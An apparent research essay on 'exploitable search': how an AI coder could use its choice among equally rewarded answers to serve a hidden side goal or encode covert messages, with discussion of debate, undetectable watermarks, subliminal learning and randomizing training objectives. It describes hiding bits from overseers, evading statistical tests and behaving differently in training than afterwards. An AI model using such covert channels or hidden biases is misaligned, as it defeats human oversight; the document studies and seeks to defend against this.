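Within that limit, the agent may choose its answers to maximize E[S(x, A(x))] for some secret reward S(x, y). Or it may send a message by picking y so that someone who sees the answer can recover extra bits z that are unrelated to the task. The Shannon capacity of the channel from z to y is the maximum number of bits per answer that can be sent reliably. The exploitable search problem is to design a game whose approximate equilibria block the secret reward or the channel while keeping the visible reward about the same.

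The secret reward matters more for safety, but nobody knows what S is. The channel version has the advantage of not mentioning S, and Pfau and Irving think that blocking the channel would roughly solve the secret reward problem too. One argument for this is that an agent able to push its answers towards any goal could choose the goal based on the message, and its answers would then reveal the message.

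This reasoning is about what the agent can do. If an agent always serves the same side goal, its answers don't depend on z and so send no message. An overseer who only looked for messages would find nothing wrong with it.

### Why a guarantee of honesty does not help

The coder picks a program before the debate starts, and the debate tests only whether that program is correct. The theorem on prover-estimator debate therefore applies equally whether the coder picks among correct programs at random or with a purpose.

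The regret bound for low-stakes settings doesn't cover this case either, because it assumes a perfect training objective, and honesty isn't one if an honest answer can still do harm. The bound's term for remaining lies, LγT, is zero for a policy that never lies, so it doesn't count this harm. Retraining the policy every few steps doesn't correct the bias, because the policy's reward never drops. In principle, the loss could continue at up to L per decision.

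Hidden bias is also a problem in high-stakes settings. Pfau and Irving treat it mainly as a low-stakes problem because a guarantee strong enough to rule out every vulnerability would probably also address hidden bias.

### Sixteen correct programs

Suppose that each task has 16 correct programs with the same reward, and that each of them serves the side goal with probability 10%, independently of the others. A coder that picks at random serves the side goal 10% of the time. A coder that looks for a suitable program fails only if none of the 16 is suitable, so it succeeds with probability

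1 − 0.9¹⁶ ≈ 81%.

Both coders earn the same reward. The choice can also carry a message. Picking one of 16 programs conveys log₂ 16 = 4 bits, so 32 answers could pass on a 128-bit encryption key. The recipient has to know the 16 programs and their order, which another copy of the model might be able to work out from the task.

| Equally rewarded answers | Side goal served, random choice | Side goal served, deliberate choice | Bits per answer |
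|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 0 |
| 4 | 10% | 34% | 2 |
| 16 | 10% | 81% | 4 |
| 64 | 10% | 99.9% | 6 |

The coder can serve its side goal and send a message in the same answer. If three programs suit the side goal, it can encode part of the message in its choice among those three, and if none does, it can choose among all 16. This gives it an average of about 1.4 bits per answer for the message, and it serves the side goal as often as it would without one.

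Real code can have far more than sixteen equally rewarded versions. Twenty independent either-or decisions give about a million. If each version had a one-in-a-million chance of serving some rare side goal, at least one would serve it about 65% of the time. The coder would still have to find that version, which could take more computation than the coder has. The versions also have to differ in ways that matter to the goal. If they differ only in variable names, probably all or none of them open a security hole, so choosing among them wouldn't help the coder.

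Approximate training gives the agent more answers to choose from, because its reward may fall short of the maximum by up to ε. If 16 programs tie for the top reward and another 48 earn within ε of it, a coder can choose from all 64.

The advantage of deliberate choice grows when harm needs several steps. Suppose an attack works only if three separate programs each contain a suitable opening. A coder that picks at random provides all three openings 0.1% of the time, while a deliberate coder does so 54% of the time. With five programs, the figures are 0.001% and 36%.

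### Who breaks the tie

Models in which one player commits first usually assume that a follower who is indifferent between responses picks the one the leader prefers. In the inspection game, the policy is indifferent between lying and not lying when the overseer checks exactly 10% of answers. The overseer then loses 0.10 per answer if the policy never lies, as this assumption implies, but 90.1 per answer if it always lies.

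Game theorists call the equilibrium under the favourable assumption a strong Stackelberg equilibrium, and the one under the adverse assumption a weak one. They often prefer the favourable assumption because, under the adverse one, the overseer wants the lowest checking rate above 10%, and no such rate exists. The choice of assumption makes little practical difference in the inspection game, because checking 11% of answers removes the tie.

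A developer who faces 16 equally rewarded programs has no such easy fix. To favor the harmless ones, the developer would have to know which ones they are, and could then have built that knowledge into the reward, which here includes everything a judge can learn from a debate. Whether the system is worth using therefore depends on the tie-breaking assumption.

Suppose a correct program is worth 1 to the developer and serving the side goal does 5 worth of damage. A coder that breaks ties in the developer's favour serves the side goal only if all 16 programs do, which almost never happens, so its programs are worth 1 on average. A coder that chooses at random averages 0.5. A coder that breaks ties against the developer serves the side goal with probability 0.81, so it averages 1 − 5 × 0.81, or about −3.

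The adverse assumption also changes which tasks a developer should set. A specification that only one program satisfies brings the side goal back to 10%, as long as the coder doesn't influence the specification. Even if this forced a clumsier program worth only 0.8, the developer's payoff would be 0.3 instead of −3.

Whether real policies break ties adversely depends on where their preferences come from. Training on the visible reward doesn't favour any of the tied answers, so the choice depends on what the model learned in earlier training, or on chance. Most of these habits are presumably harmless, such as using one style of loop more than another. Assuming adverse tie-breaking makes sense for a developer who can't rule out that earlier training left the model with a side goal.

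### Is it just underperformance?

A commenter on *Unexploitable search* objected to its example of research advice. An overseer could show the judge two lists of advice, only one of which mentions the problem the researchers have overlooked. The judge would prefer that list if it can recognize the problem when it sees it. A reward based on such comparisons would penalize the omission, so leaving the problem out is ordinary sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance. The commenter considered the central case to be an answer that does well on everything anyone can check and also does something else very subtly, such as adding a vulnerability, persuading the reader of something unrelated, or tilting an experiment towards the wrong conclusion.

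This seems right about the example, but the comparison only works if one list mentions the overlooked problem and the other doesn't. Suppose both lists come from the same policy, which mentions the problem 1% of the time. Only about 2% of pairs will then differ in this way. If the policy never mentions the problem, every comparison is a tie and the omission is not penalized.

The commenter accepts a version of this point. If a judge could recognize a flaw once someone pointed it out, then debate or critique turns the problem into exploration hacking, where training may never get a critic to point out the flaw. The judge also has to be good enough that critics do better by raising real flaws than imaginary ones, even after the policy has learned to avoid anything that looks suspicious. The commenter adds that for some flaws, even the best explanation may not be enough for a person to see the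 problem.

A reply in the same thread describes two situations in which research sabotage goes beyond sandbagging. In one, the model can easily find a harmful answer, but it is hard to find an argument against it that a person could follow. For example, a model might have a good sense of which program structures tend to break under attack without being able to show how to break any particular program. No critic could then win the debate, but randomizing the choice could still help because it spreads the policy's answers over many solutions, and nobody has to explain which of them are bad.

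The other situation is harm that builds up over many steps. An overseer who can recognize any single catastrophic step may still miss the preparation for one, for instance because each review covers only one conversation or the full history is too long to read. In the example with three openings, each program might pass a fair review on its own.

Pfau and Irving point out an overlap with multi-step reward hacking, which researchers have addressed with MONA, a training method that uses short-sighted rewards. These rewards give the agent no credit for what a step makes possible later, so training is less likely to produce a plan that spans many steps. MONA would probably not remove a hidden bias that the model already had, because each biased step still earns its full reward.

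### What an outside test can find

An overseer who suspects a particular side goal can count how often the answers serve it. In the example with 16 programs, a random coder would serve it in about 2 of 20 tasks, and a deliberate coder in about 16 of 20. A more patient coder could favor the goal only occasionally. If it served the goal 11% of the time instead of the random coder's 10%, the overseer would need about 5,700 answers for an 80% chance of noticing, at the usual 5% risk of a false alarm.

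To use such a test, the overseer needs to know how often an unbiased coder would make each choice. The example assumes a rate of 10%, but for real code nobody knows how often an innocent programmer would pick the obscure library. The overseer also has to guess the hidden goal. Testing a thousand candidate goals on an innocent coder at the 5% level would produce about 50 false alarms.

Cryptography sets a firmer limit on outside tests. Christ, Gunn and Zamir (2023), in *Undetectable Watermarks for Language Models*, looked for a way to mark a model's text so that the model's owner could later recognize it, without changing the text in any way that others could notice. Their method leaves the model's probabilities alone and changes the random numbers that the sampler uses to draw tokens:

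1. The sampler begins the reply with ordinary random numbers.
2. Once this beginning contains enough randomness, the sampler feeds it into a pseudorandom function together with a secret key. Without the key, no efficient test can tell the output of such a function from true random numbers.
3. The sampler uses that output in place of random numbers for the rest of the reply.
4. Someone with the key can recompute the numbers from the text and check whether the later tokens follow them.

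Suppose a passage contains 20 points where the model was equally likely to choose either of two words. In marked text, all 20 choices match the ones the key predicts. Unmarked text matches at each point half the time, so it matches at all 20 in about one in a million passages.

The random beginning is needed because a user can ask the same question many times. If the sampler used the same pseudorandom numbers each time, all the replies would be identical, and anyone would notice. With the random beginning, Christ and colleagues can guarantee that no efficient test will distinguish the marked model from the original, even if the tester chooses each new prompt after seeing the earlier replies. The guarantee assumes, as cryptographers routinely do, that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse.

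The method can mark a reply only if the model could have replied in other ways, because otherwise any change would be detectable. Christ and colleagues measure how much choice the model had by the reply's empirical entropy, −log₂ of the probability that the model gives exactly that reply. A reply that takes twenty even two-way choices has 20 bits of entropy.

### What watermarks imply for a trained policy

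Christ and colleagues relate their definition to steganography, which hides a message so that an eavesdropper cannot tell it exists. Their result implies that, if one-way functions exist, some ways of choosing among equally good answers create a covert channel, because they carry information to a holder of the key and look random to everyone else. In that case, no efficient test of the answers alone can certify that a policy is not using its free choice. UK AISI lists an open problem of how to prove that a system makes no "use" of its free parameters and picks arbitrarily among the equally good options. Such a proof would need other evidence, such as the weights or the way the developer trained them.

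The result does less to hide the pursuit of a secret reward. If anyone can efficiently check whether a program serves the side goal, then counting such programs is an efficient test for the bias. This test catches a coder that raises the share from 10% to 81%. It also catches one that raises the share to 11%, if the tester has enough answers and knows the normal share. An undetectable bias therefore cannot make a recognizable kind of harm noticeably more common. It can only serve goals that outsiders can't evaluate, such as leaving a mark that another copy of the model can read.

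A trained policy is also in a worse position than a watermark's owner, because the method replaces the sampler's random numbers, which a policy does not control. To get the same effect, a policy would have to compute something like a pseudorandom function inside its own network and push its token probabilities close to 0% or 100%. An operator who can read those probabilities would see one token strongly favored where an honest model might spread probability over several. The operator could also restart a reply from the middle many times and check whether it always continues the same way. These checks wouldn't be conclusive, because honest models also strongly favor one token in many places, but they would provide much more evidence than the finished text alone.

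The theorem also leaves open whether ordinary training would ever produce such a policy. The visible reward does not favor one, and current evidence does not show that a language model could compute a secure pseudorandom function internally while writing useful code.

An overseer might try to destroy a hidden message without detecting it, for example by having a different model rewrite every answer. Christ and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, no undetectable watermark can withstand every attempt to remove it. But light editing may not be enough. *Edit Distance Robust Watermarks for Language Models* (Golowich and Moitra, 2024) studies watermarks that stay undetectable and survive when an adversary inserts, deletes or replaces a constant fraction of the text. Such a watermark would presumably survive renaming the variables in a program.

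### Numbers that carry a love of owls

In experiments on subliminal learning, Cloud and colleagues (2025) found evidence that harmless-looking outputs can carry a trait from one model to another. They gave a "teacher" model an instruction such as "You love owls" and had it continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discarded any reply that contained something other than numbers in the requested format, then fine-tuned a "student" on the rest. The student started from the same base model and never saw the instruction, but it often named the owl as its favourite animal after fine-tuning.

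A teacher continuing a random-looking list can choose almost any numbers. The instruction biases that choice, but a reader couldn't tell from the numbers that it had to do with owls. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) reports that Cloud and colleagues found the effect both when they instructed the teacher and when they fine-tuned it to have the trait. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) reports that they found it reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, and also in Qwen2.5-7B.

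The strength of the effect depends heavily on how the student is trained. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) trained students on 25,800 lists from a teacher that loved cats. The student named the cat as its favourite animal 3% of the time when they updated all of its weights, and 87% of the time when they used the most restricted form of low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains a small add-on. For each setting, they report the result at the learning rate that gave the strongest transfer among students that still wrote coherent text, so the 87% is closer to a maximum than to a typical value.

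The title of *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* sums up one reading of this gap. Feng and colleagues dispute that reading because they could also strengthen the effect in other ways. Students with a large add-on barely picked up the preference from 10,000 lists, but they picked it up strongly once the researchers penalized large changes to the weights. Adding new lists also helped, but repeating the same ones did not have the same effect. Full fine-tuning could transfer the preference too, but needed orders of magnitude more data than a small add-on. Feng and colleagues suggest that all these restrictions favour simple changes to the model, and that adopting a love of cats is a simpler change than learning each list separately.

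Transfer through numbers works best when teacher and student share a base model, and it is weak otherwise. Training a model on the outputs of an unrelated model therefore carries less risk of this transfer than training it on the outputs of one with the same base. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) reports meaningful transfer from an instructed teacher in only one of four models, and no transfer of a more complex trait, the opinion that AI is superior to humans.

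Researchers still disagree about the mechanism. One line of work traces the effect to "divergence tokens", the few positions where teachers with different biases would continue a list differently. Training only on those tokens preserves the transfer, and leaving them out weakens it. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) measured how much each of two traits changed the likelihood of each token in about 7,300 teacher outputs per trait. On average, five tokens per output accounted for 71% of the total change for a tendency to give malicious responses and 67% for a preference for owls. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) explains that the student learns from this signal to shift its internal activations in one fixed direction, which has about the same effect as the teacher's instruction.

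### Selecting from answers that someone else wrote

A variant called logit-linear selection comes closest to a biased choice among acceptable answers, because the biased model writes nothing. It only selects from an existing collection of answer pairs, each with a preferred answer r⁺ and a rejected answer r⁻ to a prompt p. As Feng and colleagues describe it, the method gives each pair the score

w = [log π(r⁺ | p, s) − log π(r⁻ | p, s)] − [log π(r⁺ | p) − log π(r⁻ | p)],

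where π is the teacher's probability for an answer and s is the instruction that sets the bias. If the teacher finds the preferred answer twice as likely as the rejected one without the instruction and three times as likely with it, the score is log 1.5, or about 0.41. The researchers keep the pairs with the highest scores and train the student on them. The student can pick up the bias even though every answer was already in the collection.

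Filtering the content may not stop this kind of influence. In "phantom transfer", a teacher model that favors, say, the United Kingdom answers ordinary requests. Researchers remove all answers that mention the country, and a model told the target also removes any that hint at it. A student trained on the remaining answers still picks up the preference, sometimes even when its base model differs from the teacher's. Follow-up work found that these answers contain faint traces of the preference, which people and language models can often identify by reading the data. The lists of numbers are therefore stronger evidence than phantom transfer that a preference can pass through data without visible traces.

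An overseer can also miss the effect even after guessing the right side goal and asking about it directly. Feng and colleagues note that many students answered "Qwen", the name of the model family, when asked for their favourite animal in one word, yet mentioned the teacher's animal in everyday answers such as short stories.

These teachers had a trait that affected their choices, but none of them was trying to send anything. As in the 16-program example, a deliberate sender could give an informed recipient the four bits needed to single out one of 16 animals in a single answer, whereas passing on the cat preference took thousands of lists and a round of training. The experiments show that a bias can spread through outputs that look innocuous, but not whether a capable model could pursue a side goal this way on purpose. UK AISI's *Evaluation and Guarantees in Reinforcement Learning* asks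 for a simple benchmark task that would reveal exploitable search, and for a protocol in which one team hides such a bias and another tries to stop it. The institute says it knows of no earlier work on either question.

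## Randomization through the training objective

Outside tests cannot rule out a hidden bias, so a developer might try to change the training objective to penalize one. The methods below do this by adding a term that depends on how the policy's answers are distributed.

### Entropy bonuses and reference penalties

The entropy of a policy π on a given question measures how unpredictable its answers are:

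H(π) = −Σ π(y) ln π(y),

where the sum runs over all answers y. It is zero if the policy always gives the same answer, and ln 16, or about 2.77, if it picks evenly among 16. An entropy bonus adds β times this amount to the reward, where β is the regularization strength.

Language-model developers more often use a penalty for departing from a reference model π₀, usually the model as it was before reinforcement learning. The penalty is β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

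KL(π‖π₀) = Σ π(y) ln[π(y)/π₀(y)],

which is zero when the two models give every answer the same probability and positive otherwise. Training then maximizes the average reward minus this penalty.

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) notes that a KL penalty is an entropy bonus plus a reward for answers to which the reference model assigns high probability. If the reference model gives all answers the same probability, this reward is constant and the KL penalty has the same effect as an entropy bonus.

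Developers adopted the KL penalty mainly to keep the policy's text coherent. According to RLHF Book's *Regularization in RL, Why RL Generalizes, and Why SFT Forgets*, the first work to train language models on human feedback adjusted β during training, raising it when the policy had drifted further from the reference than intended and lowering it when the policy was closer. Some recent training runs set β to zero, which removes the KL penalty on a hidden bias.

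### The optimum keeps the reference's proportions

For a single question, the policy that maximizes reward minus the KL penalty has a simple form. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives it with a multiplier λ, which enforces the condition that the probabilities add up to 1:

1. At the maximum, the derivative with respect to each π(y) is zero, so R(y) − β(ln[π(y)/π₀(y)] + 1) + λ = 0, where R(y) is the reward.
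2. Rearranging gives ln π(y) = ln π₀(y) + R(y)/β + a constant that is the same for every answer.
3. Taking exponentials, and dividing by the total Z so that the probabilities add up to 1, gives π\*(y) = π₀(y) exp(R(y)/β)/Z.

The optimum multiplies each answer's reference probability by a factor that depends only on the answer's reward, so answers with equal rewards keep the same relative probabilities as in the reference. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) stress in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that this holds for any β.

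Suppose the reference model uses an obscure library in 90% of its correct programs and a common one in the rest. The optimal policy does the same, and a larger β won't change that. The penalty therefore discourages a bias that reinforcement learning introduces, but preserves one the reference model already had. This is a serious limitation, because a side goal could well come from the reference model's earlier training.

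An entropy bonus has no reference model from which the policy could inherit probabilities, but it spreads probability evenly across texts rather than designs. If a verbose design can be written in 2²⁰ ways and a compact one in 2¹⁰, all equally good, the optimal policy uses the verbose design 1,024 times as often, whether or not it is safer.

GX-Chen and colleagues remove the reference's preferences by changing the reward. Their method picks the good answer z that the reference finds most likely, and gives every other good answer y a reward of

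R(z) + β(ln π₀(z) − ln π₀(y)).

At the optimum, the bonus cancels the difference in reference probability, so all good answers become equally likely. With β = 0.1, a correct program with the common library would get a bonus of 0.1 × ln 9 ≈ 0.22. A safety drawback is that the method gives the largest bonuses to the passing answers with the lowest reference probability, including any false ones that the judge accepts.

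### Sampling in proportion to reward

Generative flow networks, or GFlowNets, are trained to produce a spread of outputs, each with probability proportional to its reward. *FlowRL* (Zhu, Cheng et al., 2025) describes this as probability that flows from the question, divides at each step of the answer, and reaches the finished answers in proportion to their rewards.

In a version for language models, training minimizes the square of

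ln Z + ln π(y) − R(y)/β − ln π₀(y)

for the sampled answers, while a small extra network learns ln Z. If this expression is zero for every answer, the policy is the same optimum π\* as before. The method therefore changes how training approaches the target, while the target itself still contains the reference model's preferences.

Exponentiating the reward can keep many poor answers from outweighing a few good ones. Suppose there are 10 correct answers worth 1 each and 1,000 false ones worth 0.01 each. Both groups have a total reward of 10, so a GFlowNet that sampled in proportion to the raw reward would lie half the time. Exponentiating the rewards with β = 0.1 lowers this share to 0.5%, assuming a uniform reference.

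### The price of a hidden bias

Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, derives an identity that gives the cost of any departure from the optimum. If J(π) is the policy's average reward minus its KL penalty, then

J(π) = β[ln Z − KL(π‖π\*)].

The optimal policy π\* has zero divergence from itself, so it scores β ln Z. Every other policy π scores lower by exactly β × KL(π‖π\*). This shortfall is in the reward minus the penalty, since a bias among answers with equal reward doesn't change the reward itself.

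Suppose two correct answers are equally likely under the reference policy. Always choosing the first gives a divergence of ln 2, which is a penalty of 0.069 at β = 0.1. Choosing it 60% of the time gives a penalty of only 0.002. When the bias is small, the penalty grows with the square of the bias, while the benefit to the side goal grows in direct proportion to it, so the first few percentage points of bias add almost no penalty.

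The table shows how far a policy could tilt a choice between two such answers if training left it with a given shortfall, all of it spent on the bias:

| Shortfall left by training | Largest tilt at β = 0.1 | Largest tilt at β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 80:20 | 100:0 |
| 0.001 | 57:43 | 72:28 |
| 0.0001 | 52:48 | 57:43 |

In the earlier example with 16 correct programs, with a uniform reference and β = 0.1, a coder that raises the side goal's share from 10% to 81% now loses an average of 0.18 per answer. A patient coder that raises the share to only 11% loses about 0.00006, which is probably too little for training to correct the bias.

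The same identity limits covert messages. If a message determines which of the 16 programs the coder picks, the coder's shortfall is β ln 16, or 0.28 at β = 0.1. More generally, if the average shortfall is at most α, an answer can carry at most α/(β ln 2) bits on average, because the information in an answer can't exceed the average divergence between π\* and the policy's distribution for each message. With α = 0.001 and β = 0.1, a 128-bit key would take almost 9,000 answers, compared with 32 before.

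These limits apply only where training imposes the penalty. A policy that behaves like the reference policy during training and sends its messages afterwards receives no penalty.

### Randomness against honesty

A larger β makes hidden bias more expensive, but it also makes the optimal policy lie more often. An invented task shows how sharp this conflict can be. Suppose a question has 10 correct answers worth 1 each and 1,000 false ones worth 0, and the reference gives all 1,010 the same probability. In the optimum, each correct answer is exp(1/β) times as likely as each false one, so the lying rate is

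γ = 1,000/(1,000 + 10 exp(1/β)).

| β | Lying rate of the optimum | Price of always choosing one of two equal answers | Price of a 60:40 tilt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.00002% | 0.035 | 0.001 |
| 0.1 | 0.45% | 0.069 | 0.002 |
| 0.15 | 11% | 0.104 | 0.003 |
| 0.2 | 40% | 0.139 | 0.004 |

Doubling β from 0.1 to 0.2 doubles the penalty on bias and multiplies the lying rate by almost 90. Better training would not remove these lies, because the exactly optimal policy also lies. At β = 0.2, a policy that never lied would score 0.10 below the optimum.

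A better reference model reduces the conflict. If the reference answers correctly half the time, the optimal policy lies only 0.0045% of the time at β = 0.1 and 0.67% at β = 0.2. Dymetman therefore suggests that developers choose the share of correct answers they want and calculate β from that. For a target of 90%, β should be about 0.23 if the reference is right 10% of the time, and 0.45 if it is right half the time.

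The lying rate depends on the size of β relative to the reward that a lie loses. In prover-estimator debate with five rounds and a stability parameter ρ of 2, a lie reduces the prover's reward by at most about 1/64, compared with 1 in the invented task. At β = 0.1, the optimal policy would lie almost 99% of the time on a question with the same mix of answers. To bring the lying rate back to 0.45%, the developer would have to divide β by 64, to about 0.0016. Always choosing one of two equal answers would then lower the objective by only 0.001, and favoring one of them 60:40 would lower it by only 0.00003.

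A very small β also makes exact ties important. GX-Chen and colleagues calculate that at β = 0.001, a difference of 0.1 in reward makes the better of two answers about 10⁴³ times as likely as the other, if the reference policy gives them equal probability. At β = 0.0016, a judge who scores commented code just 0.01 higher would make it about 600 times as likely as uncommented code. The judge's preference would then determine the choice, instead of chance. This may be harmless, and it leaves the policy less room for a side goal.

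### Two obstacles

Pfau and Irving considered GFlowNets and entropy bonuses as a solution to the exploitable search problem. They reason that a GFlowNet policy at its optimum samples each solution in proportion to its reward, so its choice of solution can't carry a hidden message. If the target includes a reference model, that model must also have no hidden biases. In *Unexploitable search* they give two reasons why this may not work in practice.

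One problem is that finding the optimum is probably intractable in most cases. A policy can choose evenly among all correct programs only if it can produce all of them, and real tasks can have millions. A policy may also fall short of the optimum innocently. If a coder can think of only 4 of the 16 correct programs and picks evenly among those, its divergence from the uniform choice is ln 4. A coder that knows all 16 and deliberately restricts itself to 4 has the same divergence. The shortfall is therefore a poor sign of intent, and a developer who tolerates it because the task is hard also has to tolerate deliberate bias of the same size.

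Their other reason, mentioned earlier, is that away from the optimum, varying the variable names raises entropy without making the policy safer. Suppose a function can follow one of two designs, one of which is vulnerable, and contains ten variables with two natural names each. Choosing the design at random adds 1 bit of entropy, and choosing all the names at random adds 10. A coder that varies all the names but always picks the vulnerable design has 10 of the 11 possible bits. So does a coder that picks the design at random but always gives one variable the same name. Both get the same entropy bonus, although only the first has a dangerous bias. In a long program, the choices that matter for security may make up only one bit in a thousand.

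A developer could measure entropy over designs instead of texts, but would first need a way to sort programs by design. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) offers a measure of this kind. It groups a policy's correct answers by meaning, leaves out those that reached the right result by invalid steps, and calculates the exponential of the entropy over the groups. The result, an effective number of different correct solutions, is 16 for a policy that uses 16 solutions equally often, and about 1.8 for one that uses a single solution 90% of the time and spreads the rest evenly over the other 15.

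The measure distinguishes a loss of variety from ordinary learning. A policy that replaces false answers with correct ones becomes more predictable overall, though its effective number doesn't have to fall. But a high effective number doesn't rule out a hidden bias, because many different solutions could all use the same library.

### What happens to variety in training

Experiments suggest that ordinary training with a KL penalty often loses variety that the optimal policy would keep. GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, to output either 1 or 2, with the same reward for both. Across a range of β values and several random seeds, all but one of the runs with an ordinary penalty ended up producing only one of the two numbers. In most cases it was 1, which the model was already more likely to output before training.

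The formula for the optimum explains why training doesn't correct the original preference, but it doesn't fully explain why the other number disappears, unless the original model almost never produced it. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes such disappearances to the goal of maximizing average reward, which the KL penalty merely counteracts. Training pushes a policy only weakly towards answers it rarely gives, so while the policy still gives some false answers, a common correct answer becomes more common relative to a rare one. The paper proposes dividing each reward by the answer's current probability, so that training pushes equally towards rare and common correct answers.

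This kind of collapse could strengthen a hidden bias. If a model starts with a slight preference for the library that suits its side goal, training might turn that preference into a fixed habit even though both libraries earn the same reward. Nobody has to plan this, and the final policy would look the same as one that chose the library on purpose.

Dymetman adds an explanation based on what models can represent. As β approaches zero, the ideal optimum approaches the reference model restricted to its correct answers. A real model may be unable to match that distribution, because it would have to coordinate its probabilities at every point where correct answers branch. Memorizing one correct answer is much easier. When β is small, training favours whichever reachable policy is correct most often, which may be the one that memorizes.

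He illustrates this with sequences of three digits, each 0, 1 or 2, where a sequence is correct if its first and last digits match. The policy's only input is the previous digit, so it has no access to the first one when it chooses the last. At β = 0.2, the trained policy gave 97% of its probability to 000, 111 and 222. At β = 0.1, it gave 97% to 000 alone. The six other correct sequences, which the ideal optimum would use about half the time, almost disappeared. A policy with the same limitation could have come much closer to the ideal distribution, but only by giving more wrong answers. Even a model that could represent the ideal distribution collapsed at small β, because early training pushed it so strongly towards correct answers.

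*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* proves that a KL penalty prevents collapse, meaning that the optimal policy gives every answer a probability above zero if the reference policy does. But that probability could be as low as one in a billion, and for a developer who wants to block a hidden bias, how often each answer appears matters far more than whether it is possible.

The loss of variety also shows up in measures of performance. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) note that when models are trained on tasks with checkable answers, their accuracy on a single attempt often rises while their chance of solving a problem at least once in many attempts falls. This is consistent with a policy that has narrowed to fewer approaches, but it doesn't show how many correct solutions the policy still uses on the problems it can solve. Li, Zhou and colleagues argue for replacing the usual KL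 penalty with other measures of divergence.

Changing the objective can help. With the reward bonus from GX-Chen and colleagues, many runs of the number task produced 1 and 2 almost equally often, without losing accuracy. On a creative-writing task with Qwen3-1.7B, the method raised two of the three measures of diversity compared with standard training. The third, based on the meaning of the texts, didn't improve and stayed below that of the original model. This third measure is probably the most relevant to hidden bias.

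Zhu and colleagues tested their GFlowNet-style method on models with 7 and 32 billion parameters. On six mathematics benchmarks, the larger model averaged 48.4% with this method, compared with 43.3% with PPO and 38.3% with GRPO, two standard reinforcement learning algorithms. They also had GPT-4o-mini rate the diversity of answers to problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition. The new method scored nearly twice as high as PPO, the highest-scoring standard method.

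That score covers all answers, correct or not, so it doesn't measure how much of the variety is among equally good solutions. Zhu and colleagues also divide the log-probabilities by answer length to keep training stable. This changes the target, so two equally rewarded answers keep the reference's proportions only if they have the same length.

None of these experiments planted a side goal and tried to remove it. UK AISI lists using GFlowNets, entropy bonuses and KL penalties against hidden bias as a research question, and knows of no earlier work on it. More variety is encouraging, but a policy could give varied solutions to a mathematics problem and still consistently pick one library when it writes code.

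### Penalizing what a person would not do

Since the optimum inherits the reference's preferences, a developer could use people as the reference. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, suggested this in the comments on *Unexploitable search*. He was wary of using a base model, one trained only to predict text, because it might be scheming. A base model too weak to scheme might be far less capable than people.

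His method starts from partial answers that the AI has written. A person continues each one as effectively and safely as they can, and a second model learns to imitate these continuations. Training then penalizes the policy for departing from the second model. Because the person takes over partway through an answer, the second model also covers situations that the AI created and a person might never have reached alone.

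Suppose people would import the obscure library in one program out of 100. At β = 0.1, a policy that always imports it incurs a divergence penalty of 0.1 × ln 100, or 0.46. If the reference policy imported it half the time, the penalty would be only 0.069. The divergence for a whole program is the sum of the average divergences at each token. Most of the penalty comes from the import line, because a person who continued the file after that line would use the library too.

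Greenblatt argued that such a penalty directly discourages actions that look very strange to a person, which are probably more often harmful. He doubted that Pfau and Irving's proposed game, in which an opponent guesses at side goals, would do better. He also suggested combining the penalty with other measures that correlate with harmless answers and leave fewer solutions tied for the top reward.

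Pfau at first thought the suggestion was an ordinary penalty on tokens, with the same vulnerability to trivial variation, but then agreed that it was different. He was still concerned that it limits the policy to roughly human ability. If people would find a brilliant solution once in a million attempts, the penalty for always giving it is 0.1 × ln 1,000,000, or about 1.38, which is more than the full reward of 1. The policy therefore does better by giving an ordinary answer.

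The method also needs new human samples during training, because the policy's partial answers keep changing. Pfau had in mind AI systems that do AI research at a very high level, and didn't want to assume that enough capable people would be available. He said he could imagine preferring Greenblatt's method if they were. He would first want to know how many demonstrations it needs and how long it takes to correct a bad starting point, such as a policy whose first solution imports an insecure package.

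The imitator is another weak point. Cohen, Hutter, Bengio and Russell (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, argue that keeping a policy close to a learned imitator doesn't guarantee that it stays close to the person being imitated. In an unfamiliar situation, a good statistical model is uncertain, so it gives some probability to actions the person would never take. A policy trained for reward will exploit those actions.

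For example, suppose a person would take a harmful shortcut once in a billion cases, but the imitator, trained on nothing similar, assigns it a probability of one in a thousand. At β = 0.1, the penalty for taking the shortcut falls from 2.07 to 0.69, so a shortcut that raises the reward by 1 is now worth taking. Cohen and colleagues propose an imitator that requests help when it is uncertain, but people would again have to be available to provide it.

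### Quantilizers

A KL penalty limits the average divergence, so it can allow a rare but extreme departure from the reference. Suppose people give a certain harmful answer once in a billion cases, while the policy gives it 1% of the time and otherwise follows the reference. The policy gives that answer ten million times as often as people do, but at β = 0.1 the penalty is only 0.015.

A quantilizer, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016, instead limits the probability of each answer. It starts with a trusted distribution, such as what people would do, and a fraction q. It ranks the possible answers by reward, keeps the best ones until they make up a fraction q of the trusted distribution, and samples from them in their original proportions.

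With q = 1%, each answer that remains becomes 100 times as likely as before, and all the others become impossible. Since no answer's probability grows by more than a factor of 1/q, the expected harm can't grow by more than that factor either:

expected harm of the quantilizer ≤ (1/q) × expected harm of the trusted distribution.

This bound holds for every kind of harm, including kinds nobody has thought of, so the developer doesn't have to guess the side goal. If people would introduce a certain security hole in one program out of a million, a quantilizer with q = 1% introduces it in at most one out of 10,000.

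When the reward depends only on whether an answer is correct, quantilizers are closely related to KL penalties. If q equals the share of correct answers in the trusted distribution, the quantilizer is that distribution restricted to its correct answers, which is also the limit of the KL optimum as β approaches zero. A larger q still conflicts with honesty, because the quantilizer has to fill the rest of its share with false answers. In the invented task, just under 1% of the trusted distribution's answers are correct, so a quantilizer with q = 2% lies about half the time.

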